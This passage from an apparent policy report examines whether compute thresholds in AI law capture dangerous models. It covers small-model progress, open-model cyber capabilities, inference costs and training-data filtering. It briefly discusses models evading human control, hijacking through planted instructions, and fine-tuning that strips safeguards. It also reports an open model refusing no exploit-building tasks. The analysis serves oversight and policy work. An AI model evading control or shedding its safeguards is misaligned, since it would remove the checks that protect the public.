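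These examples compare parameters, but the laws' thresholds are in FLOP. BLOOM was trained on only about 366 billion tokens, which took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half the compute of Llama 3 8B. A large model trained with little compute is not a counterexample to a compute threshold. The Falcon comparison is better evidence. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) lists Falcon 180B at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the compute of Llama 3 8B. But both models are below the European threshold, so the result shows only that the link between compute and capability is loose.

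Gupta and colleagues also point out that a small specialised model can beat a larger general one. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a test of picking out objects in images, while PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. Lowering a compute threshold would not bring a model like UniLSeg under the frontier laws, because those laws cover only general-purpose models.

Similar scores can also mean very little when both are close to what guessing would give. On GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, Llama 3 8B scored 30 percent and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31 percent, according to data collected by Epoch AI. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives 25 percent. Much stronger evidence of small models' ability came a year later, in May 2025, when DeepSeek released an 8-billion-parameter model, distilled from its large reasoning model R1,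 that scored 61 percent.

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how quickly small models improve. They define a model's capability density as

density = N_ref / N

where N is the model's parameter count and N_ref is the number of parameters that a standard reference model would need to get the same score. To find N_ref, the team trained a series of small reference models and fitted a formula for how their loss depends on size and training text. They used existing open models to convert loss into test scores, then worked backwards from a given score to a size, assuming that the reference model sees 1 trillion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model that matches a 24-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

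The highest density among 29 open models doubled about every 3.3 months, as measured by five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports that the later journal version of this study covered 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of about 11 each year.

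Some of this growth comes from overtraining. By the corrected loss formula, Llama 3 8B has the same predicted loss as a model with 23 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. That gives it a density of nearly 3 without any improvement in methods, but it took about five times the training compute. The densing law is therefore good evidence that small models are improving fast on these tests, but the training compute needed for a given score has not fallen nearly as fast.

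Xiao and colleagues also found that pruning and distillation usually produce models with a lower density than the original. Distillation still saves training compute. For example, a student with a tenth of its teacher's parameters may perform like a reference model with a twentieth of the teacher's effective size, yet have taken very little compute to train.

### The delay to one consumer graphics card

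Epoch AI measured how long frontier capabilities take to reach models that run on a single gaming graphics card. Its August 2025 analysis used the Nvidia RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 and has 32 gigabytes of memory. At about half a byte per parameter, the card can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters and leave room for the text being processed. Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the best scores of models that fit on such cards and another to the best scores of any model, then averaged the time gap between them.

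| Measure | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, users' preferences between answers | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent. Pre-training EXAONE on 14 trillion tokens took about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 27 percent of the European threshold. A developer can therefore match recent frontier performance on this test while staying well below both thresholds.

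The real delay may be longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. Consistent with this, the longest delay in the table is for LM Arena, where people judge open-ended answers. The calculation also leaves enough memory for only about 8,000 tokens of text. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens for one answer, which takes up more memory and leaves less for parameters.

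Epoch AI's newer figures cover open models of any size. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general capability index, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Few people could run these models at home. In the talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that a model as capable as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, would run on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, by late 2027. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found GLM-5.2 as capable as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. On Osman's forecast, a consumer card would therefore run a model as capable as GPT-5.2 about two years after GPT-5.2 came out. Osman calls the forecast conservative, but it is a reason not to assume that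 the shorter delays of 2025 still hold.

### Cyberattack

Small models can already do part of the work of a cyberattack. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it used a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system to showcase the model's ability to find and exploit bugs by itself. The security company AISLE then gave the relevant code to eight other models. According to The Decoder, all eight found the flaw, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has 3.6 billion active parameters. Even pre-training that model on 40 trillion tokens would take less than a tenth of the compute needed to reach the European threshold.

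This was a much easier task than the one Mythos Preview had done, because AISLE had already picked out the faulty function. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a harder test, in which software directed small models through an entire codebase with no hints about where to look. Models with as few as 3.6 billion active parameters again detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated runs, and the system found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This is good evidence that small models can help find vulnerabilities. But detecting a bug is only one step in an attack, and a defender can use the same system to find and fix it.

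In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested models on short tasks and on long attacks, which are harder. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each had five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from work for a technically minded beginner to work for an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

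AISI also ran both models on simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, and overall got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier in cybersecurity. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular technical skill or because they could not keep a long plan going. It also warns that its simulated networks are few and lack active defenders. The tests may slightly understate the open models' abilities, since AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them.

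In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a similar gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, then the strongest open model in its cybersecurity index. It also found that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on both general and cybersecurity tasks. All scores in the table are percentages.

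| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, public programming test | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench, private programming test | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF Archive Diamond, security challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench, building attacks on a browser component | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

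GLM-5.2 scores within about four points of every closed model on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, but its ExploitBench score is less than two fifths of Mythos Preview's. Judging GLM-5.2's danger by GPQA Diamond would therefore greatly overestimate it relative to the frontier, partly because the strongest models all score above 90 percent on that benchmark, which leaves little room for differences.

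The two programming tests suggest that public test scores also overstate the model's ability. GLM-5.2 scores 6 points below GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points below it on the private one, which developers cannot train for. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI, using its own software test, found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for these capability tests, so the public versions may refuse tasks that the tested versions completed. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards on ten ExploitBench tasks, the model refused none of them. An attacker may therefore get more help from a weaker open model than from a stronger closed one.

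### Biology and loss of control

There is much less evidence on biological weapons. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. But the test measures compliance and detail, not accuracy. A model that confidently gives a wrong answer counts as compliant, so the result is evidence of weak safeguards, not of dangerous skill. AISI tested only cybersecurity and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. High scores on general science questions suggest that open models could explain a lot of relevant biology, but an attacker would also need practical laboratory skill, which these questions don't test.

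Specialised biological models are a separate concern. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that a narrow focus on advanced models distracts from the harm that smaller, specialised tools could do, especially when combined with advanced models. Executive Order 14110 made some allowance for this by setting, as Cohere notes, a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models that use biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. California's SB 53 has no equivalent threshold.

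Neither government institute tested whether GLM-5.2 would try to evade human control. CAISI tested whether outsiders could hijack it by planting instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, but a model can resist hijacking and still act against its developer's wishes. The closest evidence on whether models could evade control comes from AISI's long simulated attacks, because evading control would also require carrying out a long plan without help. The open models were further behind in these attacks than on short tasks, and models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card would probably do worse.

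### Memory for rare facts

Small models have become better at reasoning without storing more facts. Experiments suggest that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, or 2 to 4 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. A better training method can enable a model to solve equations with fewer parameters, but no method lets it work out the year an obscure college opened, so it has to store that fact.

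Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested this with 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, from capital cities to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose with the logarithm of parameter count, which accounted for 91 percent of the variation. Among models of the same size, scores rose with release date by only 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the densing law applied to rare facts, they would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

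Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code on an earlier set of results and found that about 9 percent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the scoring overstated small models' performance. After corrections, Li's method put GPT-5.5 at about 1.5 trillion parameters instead of 9.7 trillion, so its estimates for closed models are unreliable. Every check still showed no improvement over time. Benjamin and Lawrence consider the densing law paper suspect for other reasons they do not set out, but they point out that the law was never meant to cover the recall of facts.

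Weak memory matters most when a small model works without outside information. A model with a search engine or a folder of scientific papers can look up many of the facts it hasn't stored, and an attacker can supply both. It still can't retrieve knowledge that nobody has written down or that it would fail to search for.

Li found that a sparse model's total parameter count predicts its factual knowledge better than its active parameter count does. Training compute reflects the active count, so a very large sparse model can store many rare facts and still be below a compute threshold.

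### A critical size for rare skills

Skills may have a similar limit. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain why a model below a critical size never learns a rare skill, even if it has enough parameters to perform it. Each skill needs some of the model's internal features, and during training the model keeps the features that reduce its average loss the most. In the team's simplified mathematical model, the value of a feature is

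u = π × λ

where π is the share of the training data in which the skill appears and λ is how much the feature helps when it does. A model with room for N features ends up with the N most valuable ones.

Suppose a common skill makes up 90 percent of the data, and its features help by 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Weighted by the skill's share of the data, the j-th feature is worth 0.9/j². A rare skill makes up 0.1 percent of the data and needs one feature that helps by 1, so that feature is worth 0.001. The first 29 features of the common skill are each worth more than that, so a model with room for fewer than 30 features never keeps the rare skill, even with unlimited training. It may learn a little of the rare skill from each example, but further training on the common skill overwrites this before the next example arrives.

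The team tested the idea on real language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. They invented two tasks, one on the order of arbitrary symbols and the other on a kind of arithmetic, and mixed examples of each into ordinary training text at different rates. Only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. Spacing the examples further apart made learning worse, even when the total number stayed the same, which supports the explanation that models forget between examples.

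However, these experiments are small, and Huang and colleagues say they did not test overtrained models or models of frontier size. The results support the idea that a critical size exists, but they don't establish the size below which a model can't learn to help with a weapon.

Such a figure also would not protect against a determined developer. In the worked example, if the rare skill's share of the data rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, its feature becomes worth 0.01, and a model with room for only 10 features will keep it. The team suggests that more frequent examples may be a more efficient way to teach a skill than a larger model. Critical size therefore makes a small general model less likely to pick up a dangerous skill by accident, but it does little to stop someone from training a small model specifically to have that skill. By the same logic, removing dangerous material from the training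 text should raise the critical size.

### What the model adds

A model that can help with an attack does not necessarily make the attack more likely. Gupta and colleagues argue that regulators should judge AI by the risk it adds beyond that of existing technology, such as search engines, and note that chemists have used computers to design drugs since the 1980s. Raman and colleagues likewise recommend comparing a model with an appropriate base case to decide whether it increases risk minimally or substantially.

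How much a model appears to add to what an attacker can do depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. GLM-5.2 adds a lot compared with a search engine, which can't work through eleven steps of a network attack, but it may add little compared with the best open model released a month earlier. If every developer uses the latest open model as the baseline, each release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available before the first capable open model, avoids this. It is also the fairer test of a threshold, because it counts the effect of all the models that the threshold missed.

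### Which harms fit which view

Hooker's view that small models now do what only large ones used to do fits harms that require a fixed level of skill, such as attacks on old, unpatched software. These attacks get no harder as models improve, so smaller models eventually become good enough to help with them. Help with a known biological weapon may belong here too, since the biology stays the same, although small models will probably take longer to reach that point because the work requires rare knowledge and laboratory skill. For such harms, a compute threshold can delay the spread of an ability but is unlikely to keep it within regulated models for long.

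Supporters of compute thresholds reply that the newest dangerous abilities still appear first in the models trained with the most compute. This argument applies to attacks on well-defended systems, where attackers have to be ahead of defenders who also use AI. AISI has consistently found closed models ahead in cybersecurity, and it counts the advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 among the largest it has seen. It treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. In its tests, that gap was six to ten months through most of 2025 and narrowed to four to seven months in 2026. The argument probably also applies to loss of control, because that depends on carrying out long plans, where the leading closed models have the clearest advantage.

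But AISI compared models by whether they were closed or open, not by training compute. Anthropic has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Mythos Preview, and most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. New dangerous abilities seem to appear first in frontier models, but the American threshold no longer reliably identifies them.

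## Cheap running and free copying as sources of risk

If a small model and a large one are equally good at helping someone carry out an attack, more people can run the small one, and each of them can afford to run it more often. If its developer publishes the parameters, nobody can take them back. The added danger depends partly on the model's size and on who controls its parameters.

### Memory

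A computer has to hold a model's parameters in memory to run it. The space needed in bytes is the number of parameters times the number of bits per parameter, divided by 8. At 4 bits, a common choice on home computers that slightly reduces accuracy, 8 billion parameters take up 4 gigabytes and 400 billion take up 200 gigabytes.

The table compares these sizes with two other models. A compute-optimal model with 34 billion parameters has the same predicted loss as Llama 3 8B. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It is a sparse model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

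| Model | Memory at 4 bits | RTX 5090 cards needed to hold it | FLOP per token | Tokens from 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4 GB | 1 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 6.3 billion |
| 34 billion parameters | 17 GB | 1 | 6.8 × 10^10 | 1.5 billion |
| 400 billion parameters | 200 GB | 7 | 8.0 × 10^11 | 125 million |
| Kimi K3 | 1,400 GB | 44 | 2.1 × 10^11 | 480 million |

An 8-billion-parameter model fits on most laptops. At the 2025 price that Epoch AI used, seven RTX 5090 cards cost up to $17,500 and 44 cards cost up to $110,000, not counting the rest of the machine. Those prices are too high for most individuals but not for a well-funded criminal group, which could also rent chips by the hour.

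Overtraining accounts for only a small part of this range. It lets a model with 8 billion parameters match one with 34 billion, which also fits on a single card, but not one with 400 billion. To match the 400-billion-parameter model, a developer could realistically use one with about 133 billion parameters, which needs three cards instead of seven. Moving a capability from a rack of chips to a laptop takes distillation or better algorithms as well as overtraining.

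The memory needed to run a model limits attackers only if they have its parameters, so this mechanism requires open weights or theft. Small models are easier to steal. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, copying 4 gigabytes takes about five minutes, while copying 200 gigabytes takes about four and a half hours and gives a security team more time to notice.

### Cost per token and the number of copies

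The last column of the table shows how much text each model can produce with a fixed compute budget of 10^20 operations. An Nvidia A100 running at its full rated speed performs that many operations in about four days. If one attempt at breaking into a network takes a million tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model can make 6,250 attempts within that budget, and the 400-billion-parameter model can make 125.

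Cheap attempts matter because computer security relies on attackers having limited time. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) explains that skilled attackers have had to choose between focusing on a few valuable targets and running simple automated tools against thousands. Traditional defences depend on attackers being unable to work through several layers of protection at every target. A sufficiently skilled model that is cheap to run would let them do this, so a small company that was never worth a human expert's time could face a sustained, tailored attack.

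The same arithmetic determines how many copies of a model can run at once. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that the chips used to train a frontier model can then run a huge number of copies of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the number in the millions. Ord treats this number as a measure of how strongly a new model can affect the world as soon as it is ready.

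Overtraining raises the number of copies a developer can run on its training chips in two ways. Llama 3 8B takes less than a quarter as much compute per token as the 34-billion-parameter model with the same predicted loss, so the same chips can run about four times as many copies. Training it also takes 5.5 times as much compute. If the two training runs last equally long, its developer has 5.5 times as many chips and can run about 23 times as many copies.

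Neither effect requires open weights. A developer who serves a small model through a paid service can offer it cheaply to a great many customers, some of whom may be attackers, but can also detect and limit unusually heavy use. However, monitoring adds proportionally more overhead for a small model. A separate 8-billion-parameter monitoring model that reads every token doubles the compute needed to serve an 8-billion-parameter model, but adds only 2 percent for a 400-billion-parameter model. The percentage increase in financial cost is smaller than the increase in compute, because chips process input text more efficiently than they generate output.

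### Use without a provider

A company that runs a model for its customers can keep records, refuse requests and close accounts. *Beyond Training* rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict a model's use, and finds that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial services. Those fifteen are ready only if the provider cooperates and the user is no more than moderately skilled. None of the twenty is adequate against a provider backed by a powerful state.

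With open weights, users can run a model themselves instead of going through a provider. Fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside the model, leaving only controls outside it. Some open models have weak safeguards to begin with. NIST reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations when the British and American institutes tested it.

Small models add to the risk because people can run them on their own laptops. Someone who wants to run Kimi K3 will probably rent the hardware from a cloud company, which then knows who the customer is and can end the contract. Several researchers have proposed making such identity checks compulsory. The cloud company may not see what the model writes, but a government can intervene through it, which isn't possible when a model runs on a laptop. Forkast notes that even K3, whose parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, can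 run on machines with no internet connection, although far fewer people own suitable machines.

### Release that nobody can reverse

Once people have downloaded a model's parameters, its developer can't recall them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report as saying there is no way to carry out "a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". The developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. The UK's AI Security Institute calls the growing cyber capabilities of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

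Once a model is published, it cannot be recalled, whatever its size. More people will usually have copies of a small model, but an attacker who can afford to run a large one needs only a single surviving copy.

This makes errors from a compute threshold more serious for open models. If a regulator discovers that a closed model below the threshold is dangerous, its provider can add safeguards or withdraw it. Discovering the danger of an open model after its release is too late, which is one argument for making release itself a legal trigger.

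Tests before release also can't show how dangerous an open model will become, because other people may later fine-tune it, connect it to better tools or run it on cheaper chips. In cybersecurity, defenders gradually reduce the danger by fixing the flaws that an old model can exploit. Most biological knowledge has no similar remedy, so a model that could help make a pathogen would stay dangerous for much longer.

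### The benefits of small models

The features of small models that worry regulators also make them useful. A doctor or lawyer can run one on an office computer without sending confidential documents to another company. Monitoring by a provider conflicts with that confidentiality, and *Beyond Training* notes that checking individual queries intrudes on privacy much more than checking training runs does.

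Researchers benefit because they can afford to train small models from scratch and compare them. For their study of safeguards, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Each run takes about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than an eight-hundredth of the compute used to train the 400-billion-parameter teacher in the distillation example. Open weights also let other researchers repeat an experiment on exactly the same model.

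Overtraining has mixed effects on competition. It raises the cost of building a model and lowers the cost of serving it, which favours companies that can spread a large initial investment over many customers. But if a company publishes the model's parameters, everyone else also benefits from the lower serving cost. A small firm can then build a product without paying a larger rival for every token or worrying that the rival will withdraw the model.

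Defenders can use small models to check their own software. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open models let more organisations do this, including for older systems that receive little attention. Low running costs also help, because a defender needs to search all of its code while an attacker needs to find only one flaw. But finding a flaw protects nobody until users install a fix, and many of the older systems Moonshot mentions have no one to write a fix. Defenders are therefore likely to benefit more slowly and less evenly than attackers.

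### Longer reasoning in place of more training

A model performs a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so it can use more compute on a hard question by writing more tokens. Each step a reasoning model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can divide a problem into parts, notice a mistake and try another approach. On three tests of science and mathematics, reasoning models matched ordinary models of similar size trained with ten times as much compute, according to Ruiloba Portilla.

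In his August 2026 analysis of this substitution, he concludes that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference compute, which would mean 25 times as many tokens. His token counts for GPQA Diamond differ by a factor of only 14. Both figures fall within an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson of 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. On a test of reasoning about long texts, Ruiloba Portilla found that the increase was about tenfold.

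However, he counts tokens, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. A compute-optimal model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third as many parameters, so generating 14 to 25 times as many tokens takes only 5 to 8 times as much inference compute. If a developer trains two models on the same text and one has a tenth of the parameters, the smaller one is more overtrained and uses a tenth as much compute per token. Inference compute then rises by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.5, if the measured exchange rate holds for such a pair. A developer who cuts training compute by shrinking the model may therefore need much less extra inference compute to compensate than the headline figure suggests.

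Returns still diminish, but newer models can generally use more reasoning tokens before extra ones stop helping. The gain per additional token shows no consistent trend. His data are sparse, rely on estimated training compute for most closed models, and come mostly from subjects with checkable answers. They also leave out repeated sampling with a filter for good answers, the method that most strongly favoured overtrained models in the experiments by Roberts and colleagues.

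The exchange rate also depends on the task, as his comparison of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b showed. The larger model uses only about 1.4 times as much compute per token and gains more from each token on hard programming, so it is the better choice there. But each comparison uses only two reasoning-effort settings per model. The smaller model also needs less memory. At 4 bits it takes about 10 gigabytes, which fits on one RTX 5090, while the larger model takes 58.

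### Does heavy inference make open weights matter less?

Ord argues that heavy use of inference would somewhat reduce both the benefits and the risks of open weights. He imagines that training compute levels off at about the scale of GPT-5 and that developers improve performance by using 100 times as much inference. Someone who steals or downloads such a model avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay for every answer. If running the model accounts for most of the total cost, getting the parameters for free saves relatively little.

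Overtraining weakens this argument because it moves costs from running a model to training it, and a thief or downloader doesn't pay for training. A developer who expects heavy inference has a strong reason to overtrain, as Sardana's team showed for a large volume of ordinary use and Roberts and colleagues showed for repeated sampling. Meta paid for the extra training of Llama 3 8B, and everyone who has since run the model has benefited from the lower running costs.

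Those savings are modest compared with the increase Ord imagines. If each token costs about a quarter as much, a 100-fold increase in inference still raises the total cost about 24-fold. Someone who wants millions of answers would still pay a lot, so Ord's argument holds for uses that need scale. The savings could be much larger for tasks whose answers a computer can check, where the optimal model is even smaller.

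Ord makes an exception for people who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as acquiring information for a chemical or biological weapon. Reliance on inference increases the danger from these people, because they can make up for a weaker model by using far more inference on those tasks. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3 at launch, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. At that price, the 1.6 million tokens that the less heavily trained models needed on GPQA Diamond would cost $24.

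This exception covers much of what the frontier laws are about. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the deaths or damage from a single incident, and an attacker who needs only one success can afford to spend heavily on it. Ord's argument is therefore more reassuring about large-scale crime such as fraud than about the rare disasters that compute thresholds are meant to prevent.

He also suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference. Extending Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rates gives a similar figure, between about 3,000 and 16,000 times as many tokens. But performance would probably level off long before that, and Ruiloba Portilla thinks his results slightly weaken the concern. Ord also accepts that the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training compute, and he does not recommend abandoning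 thresholds.

### Falling prices

The price of a given level of performance has fallen very quickly. Ruiloba Portilla cites an Epoch AI estimate of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50-fold, and an estimate by Scher of 82-fold per token. He also measured the cost of running every test in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which accounts for some models writing more tokens than others, and found that it fell at a median rate of 73-fold a year.

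The rate is uncertain. When he weighted the estimates for different performance levels by their statistical precision, he got an absurd average of 32,000-fold a year, because OpenAI's o1, an early and expensive reasoning model, distorted the estimate for one level. Without that level, the average was 27-fold a year.

Overtraining explains only a small part of this. Models have been shrinking relative to the compute-optimal size by a factor of about 1.7 a year, which reduces compute per token by the same factor for a given amount of training. Most of the rest must come from better algorithms, distillation, cheaper chips and any fall in developers' profit margins.

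If prices fall 50-fold a year, the remaining 24-fold increase in Ord's scenario disappears in about ten months. If they fall 9-fold a year, it disappears in about seventeen. These trends describe the cheapest model at each level of performance, so an attacker benefits fully only by moving to newer models. A model downloaded in 2024 stays the same size, though better chips and software make it cheaper to run.

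Cheap inference could also feed back into training. Ord describes a cycle in which a developer lets a model reason at length, trains a new model to give the same answers without the reasoning, and repeats. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, and within three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. When Ord wrote in October 2025, nobody had publicly shown the cycle working on that scale for language models, and he lists several ways it could stall. Ruiloba Portilla considers the cycle a more serious challenge to thresholds than longer reasoning alone, because small, cheap models make it affordable to generate the text the cycle requires.

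### Safeguards that survive release

Developers usually make a model safer by training it to refuse dangerous requests. This changes its behaviour but removes little of what it knows, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can reliably undo the training. Keeping dangerous material out of the training text is more durable, because the model never learns it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with text related to biological threats. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which made up about 8 percent of the main training text. In one version, they removed all the flagged documents. In another, they used a small classifier to restore the harmless ones for the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training.

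The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. That is an impressive result for a model that anyone can modify, but the attack takes only about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a day's work for one A100 at 40 percent of its rated speed. An attacker might find it harder to collect that much specialised text than to pay for the compute.

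Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information they were given, for instance through a search tool. Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful requests disrupt its internal processing, helped with this. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

In October 2026, Moonshot applied filtering to a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws grew steadily during its later training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both, kept ordinary programming tasks, and compared the result with a version trained with both included. In the test, each model received the source code of real software such as the Linux kernel, a short hint, and three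 attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. One likely reason is that exploiting a flaw draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, whereas much of the biology in the other study is separate facts. Moonshot also started filtering late. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the model kept what K3 had already learned.

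Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing a model that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Under that rule, a company may publish more capable models whenever closed models improve. One company's restraint also achieves little if attackers can download another open model with a higher score, such as V4.1-Flash.

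K3.1 Pro is also poor evidence about small models because it has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Filtering may work better on small models, since their limited capacity makes them less likely to learn a rare skill from the few examples that slip through. But small models also rely more on documents and search tools for information they can't store, and filtering the training data doesn't protect against what they find there.

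## Thresholds in emissions law

American air pollution law has sorted factories and power plants by size since the 1970s. Regulators have long dealt with companies that deliberately stay just below a threshold, and with small sources that fall below every threshold but together cause a lot of pollution. They have also had to deal with a statutory threshold that stopped making sense.

### Major sources and potential to emit

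The main federal statute is the Clean Air Act, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers with the states. Its strictest duties apply to "major sources", plants that emit at least a set number of tons of a pollutant each year. This threshold depends on the programme, and a ton is 2,000 pounds.

| Programme | Threshold, tons a year | Main duty above it |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic pollutants | 10 of any one, or 25 of any combination | Match the best-controlled plants of the same kind |
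| Building a plant where the air is clean | 100 for 28 listed types of plant, 250 for others | Install the best available control technology |
| Building a plant where there is too much ozone | 100, 50, 25 or 10, lower where the air is worse | Reach the lowest achievable emissions and offset the rest |
| Operating permits | Generally 100 | Hold one permit that lists all the plant's duties |
| Greenhouse gases | 75,000, and only if the plant needs a construction permit anyway | Install the best available control technology |

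The Act adds up the emissions of everything on one site under common control, so a company can't avoid a threshold by treating each boiler as a separate plant. The American AI laws similarly add the compute used for fine-tuning to that of the original training run, but they don't appear to add a teacher model's compute to its student's.

A plant is a major source if it could emit that much, even if it never does. Its potential to emit, in tons a year, is

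hourly emissions in pounds × 8,760 / 2,000

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. A boiler that gives off 60 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour has a potential of 263 tons. If its owner runs it for only 4,000 hours, it emits 120 tons, but it still exceeds a threshold of 250. The owner can avoid this by accepting a permit that caps operation at 8,000 hours, which reduces the potential to 240 tons. Regulators call such a plant a synthetic minor source. The cap must be enforceable, so the owner has to keep records that an inspector can check.

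Training compute measures what a developer has already done, whereas potential to emit estimates the most a source could emit. California's SB 53 is slightly forward-looking, because it covers a developer from the start of a training run that the developer intends to take past the threshold. For an open-weight model, a closer equivalent would be an estimate of what the model could do after other people had fine-tuned it and given it better tools. None of the AI laws requires that estimate, which would be much harder to make than multiplying an hourly emission rate by the 8,760 hours in a year.

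A developer who stops training at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP is also treated more leniently than the owner of a synthetic minor source, who has to accept an emissions limit and prove that the plant keeps to it. If the developer has no larger model, it has no obligations to the American states and need not tell them that the model exists. A duty to register training runs above, say, half the threshold would be a small burden on developers and would show regulators which runs fall just below the threshold.

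### Plants that drop below the threshold

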